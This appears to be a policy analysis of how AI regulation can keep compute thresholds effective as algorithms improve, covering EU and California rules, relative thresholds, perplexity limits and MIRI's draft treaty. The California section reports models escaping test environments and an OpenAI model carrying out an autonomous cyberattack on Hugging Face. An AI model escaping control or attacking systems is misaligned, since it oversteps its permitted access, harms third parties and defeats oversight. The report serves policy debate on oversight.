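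This may be temporary. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5, because developers were scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and further growth would then require larger budgets. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models but doesn't appear to have published their training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. That forecast also relies on continued growth in compute, and it doesn't count equally capable models below that threshold.

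Under a cap, the performance effect still operates, but no company can use its extra chips to train a larger model and reveal the danger early. Capabilities improve for everyone at the cap at the rate that better algorithms allow. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate this rate at about 0.3 units a year with training compute held constant. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, so a comparable advance would take about three and a half years. It would take about ten years at the low end of their range, 0.1 units a year, and about two years at the high end, 0.5 units a year.

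## Ways to keep a limit effective as algorithms improve

### Amending the number

The simplest response to better algorithms is to change the compute threshold in the law. In the EU, Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission can do this without a new law, though the European Parliament and the member states can block an amendment. In California, a state department must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but the legislature decides.

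*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that Article 51(3) contains no formula for adjusting the threshold. The Commission therefore has to judge when a change is due. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which dates from 2023, but that it hadn't committed to doing so. He expected dozens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

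The Commission can also designate individual models that the threshold misses. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, cites an internal document that gave low priority to further rules on the criteria for designation. The Commission can still designate models under the criteria already in the Act, though providers have less guidance on how it would decide.

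Which way the Commission should move the threshold depends on what the threshold is meant to cover. If it is meant to cover only the leading models, the Commission would have to raise it about as fast as their compute grows, which has been four- or fivefold a year according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. If it is meant to cover a fixed level of capability, the Commission would have to lower it as fast as algorithms improve. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. After two years, a threshold of 10^25 would have to rise to 1.6 × 10^26 for the first aim or fall to 1.1 × 10^24 for the second, a 144-fold difference.

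Whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on what it is for. If they want early warning of new dangers, they can raise it for as long as the leading developers keep using more compute. If they want to supervise everyone who can build a model with a known dangerous ability, they have to lower it, and will eventually be supervising many small developers.

Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. This would reduce the Commission's workload. But if McCandlish is right that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26, it would also remove the presumption of systemic risk from some of the best models. Developers of video generators would benefit even more, since no video generator is known to have exceeded 10^26.

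Frequent changes also make planning harder, because a developer could begin a training run under one threshold and finish it under another. The Commission could avoid most of this problem by announcing each change in advance and applying it only to runs that start later.

### A line relative to the largest run

A relative threshold adjusts without an amendment to the law. For example, a regulator could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. If the largest run took 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26 FLOP, and it would rise to 4 × 10^26 once a developer completed a run of 4 × 10^27.

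Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, who wrote *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models each kind of line would cover. They used 296 models released between 2017 and 2023, from Epoch AI's database of notable models, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They projected the world's total AI compute. One source suggested growth of 3.4-fold a year and another 6.3-fold. They gave the first three times as much weight, which produced a median of about 4.1-fold.
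2. They assumed that developers would spend 40 per cent of this compute on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after that.
3. They estimated the size of the largest run. In past years it had usually taken between 10 and 50 per cent of the year's training compute, and they allowed for more companies training at the largest scale in future.
4. They divided the rest among smaller models according to the historical pattern, in which models ten times as large receive 8 to 12.6 times as much compute in total.

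| Line | What the forecast counts | Median | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | All models by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | All models by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| A tenth of the largest run so far | Models released each year, 2025–2028 | 14–16 | 6–35 |

The relative line looks far less demanding than it is because its figure is for a single year. Over four years it would cover about 60 models, which is well under half the number above 10^25 but not much below the 81 above 10^26. Its advantage over a fixed line would grow later, since Kumar and Manning expect the number of models crossing a fixed line to rise each year, while the number above a relative line stays fairly steady.

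Their figures for 2023 show why the number of models above the line stays steady. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. All the models within a factor of ten of it, including Gemini Ultra, used a total of 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP, about 2.4 times as much as Gemini Ultra alone. If every developer used four times as much compute, that ratio would stay the same, and so would the number of models above the line. The number rises only if more developers train models close to the largest in scale.

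The forecasts may be too low because the database leaves out models that few people use or cite. However, the count also includes models available only in China, which neither the EU nor the United States would regulate.

A relative threshold keeps a regulator's workload manageable, but it makes the problem of improving efficiency worse. The threshold rises while the compute needed for any given capability falls, so models with what were once leading capabilities drop out of supervision sooner than they would under a fixed threshold. This is acceptable only if new dangers appear first in the largest runs, but OpenAI's GPT-5 was better than its predecessor and took less compute.

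One wasteful run could also distort the line. If a company used 10^28 operations on a model that turned out to be mediocre, the line would rise to 10^27 and every rival below that would be exempt. A regulator could reduce this risk by using the average of the five largest runs. Hooker's version, which covers the top 5 to 10 per cent of models on an index of several measures, would also be less sensitive to a single run.

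Developers would need to know the limit before they started training, but companies often keep their compute totals secret. The regulator would have to collect these totals confidentially and publish a limit each year.

A relative line could be more useful for specialised systems if the regulator ranked each kind separately. The genome model Evo 2, at 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, is the largest of the biological models its developers list. A line at a tenth of that would cover the protein models ESM 3 and xTrimoPGLM, but not the smaller version of Evo 2. The regulator would not have to guess a figure for biology in advance, as the officials behind President Biden's order did. But the same method would pick out the largest image generators whether or not they were dangerous, so a regulator would still need a reason to supervise a field before ranking its models.

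### A lower line with a company-size test

Another way to allow for better algorithms is to set the compute threshold low and exempt small companies. Anthropic proposed a test of this kind in its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, and later sent members of Congress a draft bill based on it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework would cover only developers that train very large models and have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget of more than $1 billion.

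California's SB 53 already reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The research condition would add companies that have raised a lot of money but sell little or nothing, because a company could train a very capable model long before it had a product.

The draft bill would require these developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators would review the developers regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, so this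 power would rarely apply to an image generator or a game-playing agent. The draft, which is private and at an early stage, would also override some state AI laws.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to setting the compute threshold as low as 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his remarks of 30 November 2026, which followed a call for federal legislation by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Leading models take roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times as much, so Sacks expects the threshold to cover developers of much weaker systems. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so the rules might protect them from competition.

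This is a serious objection to a threshold based on compute alone. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a run of 10^25 operations cost only about $7 million. The objection is much weaker against Anthropic's framework, because a small company that trained such a model would meet neither financial condition. EconoTimes doesn't say which bill contains the 10^25 threshold or whether that bill also considers company size. The comparison with 10^27 may also make the affected models seem weaker than they are, since McCandlish claims that some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations.

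Small developers might still bear some of the cost indirectly. Baker Botts expects rules on testing and incident reporting to shape companies' contracts with their AI suppliers, and a large customer might demand the same safeguards from an exempt supplier.

The size test, however, exempts some companies that can afford to do dangerous things. A start-up that spent $300 million a year on research would be well below the $1 billion threshold, but at 2024 prices that sum would pay for more than 40 runs of 10^25 operations. As algorithms improve, each run produces a more capable model. A law could address this by giving every developer above the compute line a few inexpensive duties, such as notifying the government and reporting incidents, and reserving audits for large developers.

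Neither financial condition depends on what a company trains. If Anthropic or OpenAI replaced its transformers with a new design that needed a hundredth of the compute, it would still be large enough to meet the financial part of the test. But it might no longer meet the "very large models" part, and a company is covered only if it meets both. To keep such a company covered, a legislature would have to let company size alone trigger some duties, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest.

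### California's plan for testing and oversight

In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency, with advice from four outside experts, recommended rules that focus on how models behave and how companies control them. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes safety standards set by the state and independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Companies would need a proven way to shut their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

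The emphasis on every stage follows dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts one from July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out. Tests required only before release would have come too late. A regulator might have learned from a compute threshold that OpenAI was training a large model, but not whether the model would attack another company.

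Tests of this kind can apply to any architecture, since evaluators don't need to know how a system's layers work to check whether it breaks into a computer. But the tests have to suit the system. A genome model can't answer questions about weapons, so evaluators would have to examine the sequences it designs.

Someone also has to decide which companies to test. According to the governor's announcement, the standards apply to all AI companies. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, says they apply to large frontier companies, and warns that there aren't enough qualified evaluators to audit even every leading laboratory in depth. The state will therefore probably keep using compute or revenue to choose companies, even if the tests determine what happens to them.

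Under the plan, companies would also report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research, which the state could cap. The cap is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. It would target algorithmic progress directly, whereas a limit on training runs becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

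A percentage limit allows more research as a company's total compute grows, though. A company that may use 10 per cent of its compute for automated research can do four times as much of it if its total quadruples. Wiblin also points out that companies could relabel research as other work unless the law defines AI research carefully. An AI agent that fixes a fault in training software could be doing research or ordinary maintenance.

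None of this is law yet. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* notes that legislators could propose bills from 7 December 2026. By default, a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, about 14 months after the recommendations. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, developers would need about an eighth of the compute for the same capability by then. A law could take effect at once if two-thirds of each house voted for it, or about three months after a special session if it passed in one. But Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, didn't mention the cap on automated research when he welcomed the report, according to Wiblin.

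### Comparing models by perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the text has N tokens and the model gave the correct token at position i a probability of p_i, its log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p_i

This is the same quantity as the loss in the equal-compute experiments, and lower values are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69.

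The great advantage of limiting log-perplexity instead of compute is that better pre-training algorithms wouldn't erode the limit. A developer who reached a log-perplexity of 0.75 with a tenth of the compute would still have a model at 0.75. Developers can also measure the loss repeatedly during training and stop a run before it crosses the limit, whereas knowing a run's total compute in advance doesn't tell them how good the resulting model will be.

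Comparing companies takes some care. Developers divide text into tokens differently, and a longer token is harder to predict because it contains more text. Microsoft could report 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, only because it used OpenAI's test text and the same division into tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, suggested that other companies might need to report bits per byte instead:

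bits per byte = L / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

A loss of 0.8 with four-byte tokens and a loss of 1.0 with five-byte tokens both come to about 0.29 bits per byte, so the two models predict the text equally well.

Interpreting any given score is harder. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the lower loss necessarily caused the jump in mathematics, because everything else about the models was also improving. A regulator who set a limit at 0.70 would be guessing, much as legislators did when they chose compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

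A limit would also give developers a reason to score badly. If the test text was mostly ordinary prose, a company could train mainly on mathematics and computer code and produce a model that was poor at predicting that text but very good at hacking. The regulator would need to use varied text and keep it secret.

Mowshowitz's main objection is that perplexity covers only pre-training and so misses "at least half the picture", as the similar scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 show. AlphaGo Zero, which learned from its own games, is an even clearer case. Silver and colleagues also trained a network to imitate expert human players. That network predicted the experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was a much stronger player. How well a system predicts human behaviour can be a poor guide to its ability if it learns by being scored on its results.

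The measure works well for hybrids and state-space models that predict the next token, because they assign probabilities to text the same way a transformer does. Diffusion language models need an agreed scoring method, because their scores depend on the order in which they fill in the blanks.

Perplexity doesn't carry over to image generators. Researchers can calculate an upper bound on a similar score, in bits for each colour value of each pixel, but most of those bits describe fine detail that people barely notice. In Ho, Jain and Abbeel's early diffusion experiments, a change to the training objective greatly improved the images but made the bound slightly worse, from 3.70 to 3.75 bits. A regulator using that score would have ranked the better image generator below the worse one.

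### Hard caps with limits on research

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It has a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Without the second cap, anyone could keep improving the large models that already exist.

The reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero would fall under even a 10^23 cap. It took between 2 × 10^22 and 7 × 10^22 operations, assuming Epoch AI's range of utilisation. A developer might need approval for such a run, but its size alone wouldn't make it illegal.

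The caps apply to every architecture, which makes them simple but blunt. Barnett, also of MIRI, would exempt narrow, safe training.

A cap might also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) counts how many of 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 would have been possible under various limits. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware.

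A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of them. So would a limit of eight H100 chips. Three examples show how little some important ideas required:

- The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, on hardware with less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.
- FlashAttention, which calculates attention faster without changing the result, took about 6 × 10^20 operations on the equivalent of two or three H100s.
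- ZeRO, a method of spreading a model across many chips, took a negligible number of operations but needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

The first two would have been well within the draft treaty's limits. The transformer experiments used 1/250 of the 10^22 operations at which the treaty begins to require approval. ZeRO would have needed a monitored facility, because its hardware exceeded the treaty's allowance of 16 H100s. The treaty is also looser in one respect than the limits Barnett imagined in the study. It limits each training run rather than everything a researcher computes over a period, so a researcher could do any number of small runs.

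He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This supports the research restrictions that his colleagues at MIRI propose, but his method has weaknesses that could bias the result in either direction. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later work that shows whether an idea holds at large scale, so they understate how much compute innovation took. But researchers who had plenty of compute had little reason to economise, and under a cap they would probably find ways to test the same ideas with less.

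The past may also be a poor guide, because researchers are using more compute. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median such innovation will take 10^24 operations by 2028, on hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, and caps below those levels might then slow progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest efficiency gains grow with scale, which is another reason to think caps might slow progress.

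The study doesn't cover diffusion or reinforcement learning. But most of the equal-compute comparisons between diffusion and next-token models used no more than 10^20 operations per run, a hundredth of the treaty's lower threshold. A cap would therefore leave researchers free to explore alternatives to the transformer at that scale. This is one reason the treaty would restrict the research itself.

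The cap also depends on small clusters staying harmless, and *The Closing Window* gives no date by which they might become dangerous. It does describe how a developer could get around the cluster limit without a better algorithm, by using distributed training to divide one run among several clusters that exchange their results. A cluster of sixteen H100s running at 30 per cent of peak speed performs about 1.5 × 10^23 operations in a year, so seven such clusters, each small enough to operate without monitoring, could together exceed the treaty's training cap within a year.

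Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or reducing their permitted size. Internet providers could look for the data traffic that distributed training produces, although a skilled operator might disguise it. Each measure requires governments to watch more people more closely, and Barnett accepts that smaller limits make monitoring more intrusive.

He thinks that governments would need to restrict some research if they wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months. For scientific freedom, this is the most troubling part of the proposal. FlashAttention has no dangerous content, and it makes ordinary uses of AI cheaper and more energy-efficient. But it also lets a developer get more out of a permitted cluster, so a government trying to preserve the cap would have a reason to stop work like it. Regular interviews would heavily burden researchers who had done nothing wrong,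 and governments might also be unwilling to let foreign inspectors into their classified programmes.

The economic cost would also be high. Nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or, without an exception, Evo 2, and investors have paid for data centres expecting models to keep improving. MIRI's researchers would reduce the cost by letting people keep using existing models. Barnett acknowledges that limits on innovation would delay AI's benefits along with its risks, but thinks safer development justifies some delay. Anyone who thinks human extinction from AI is very unlikely will think the harm from delay far outweighs the gain in safety, and the experiments on compute and efficiency can't settle that disagreement.
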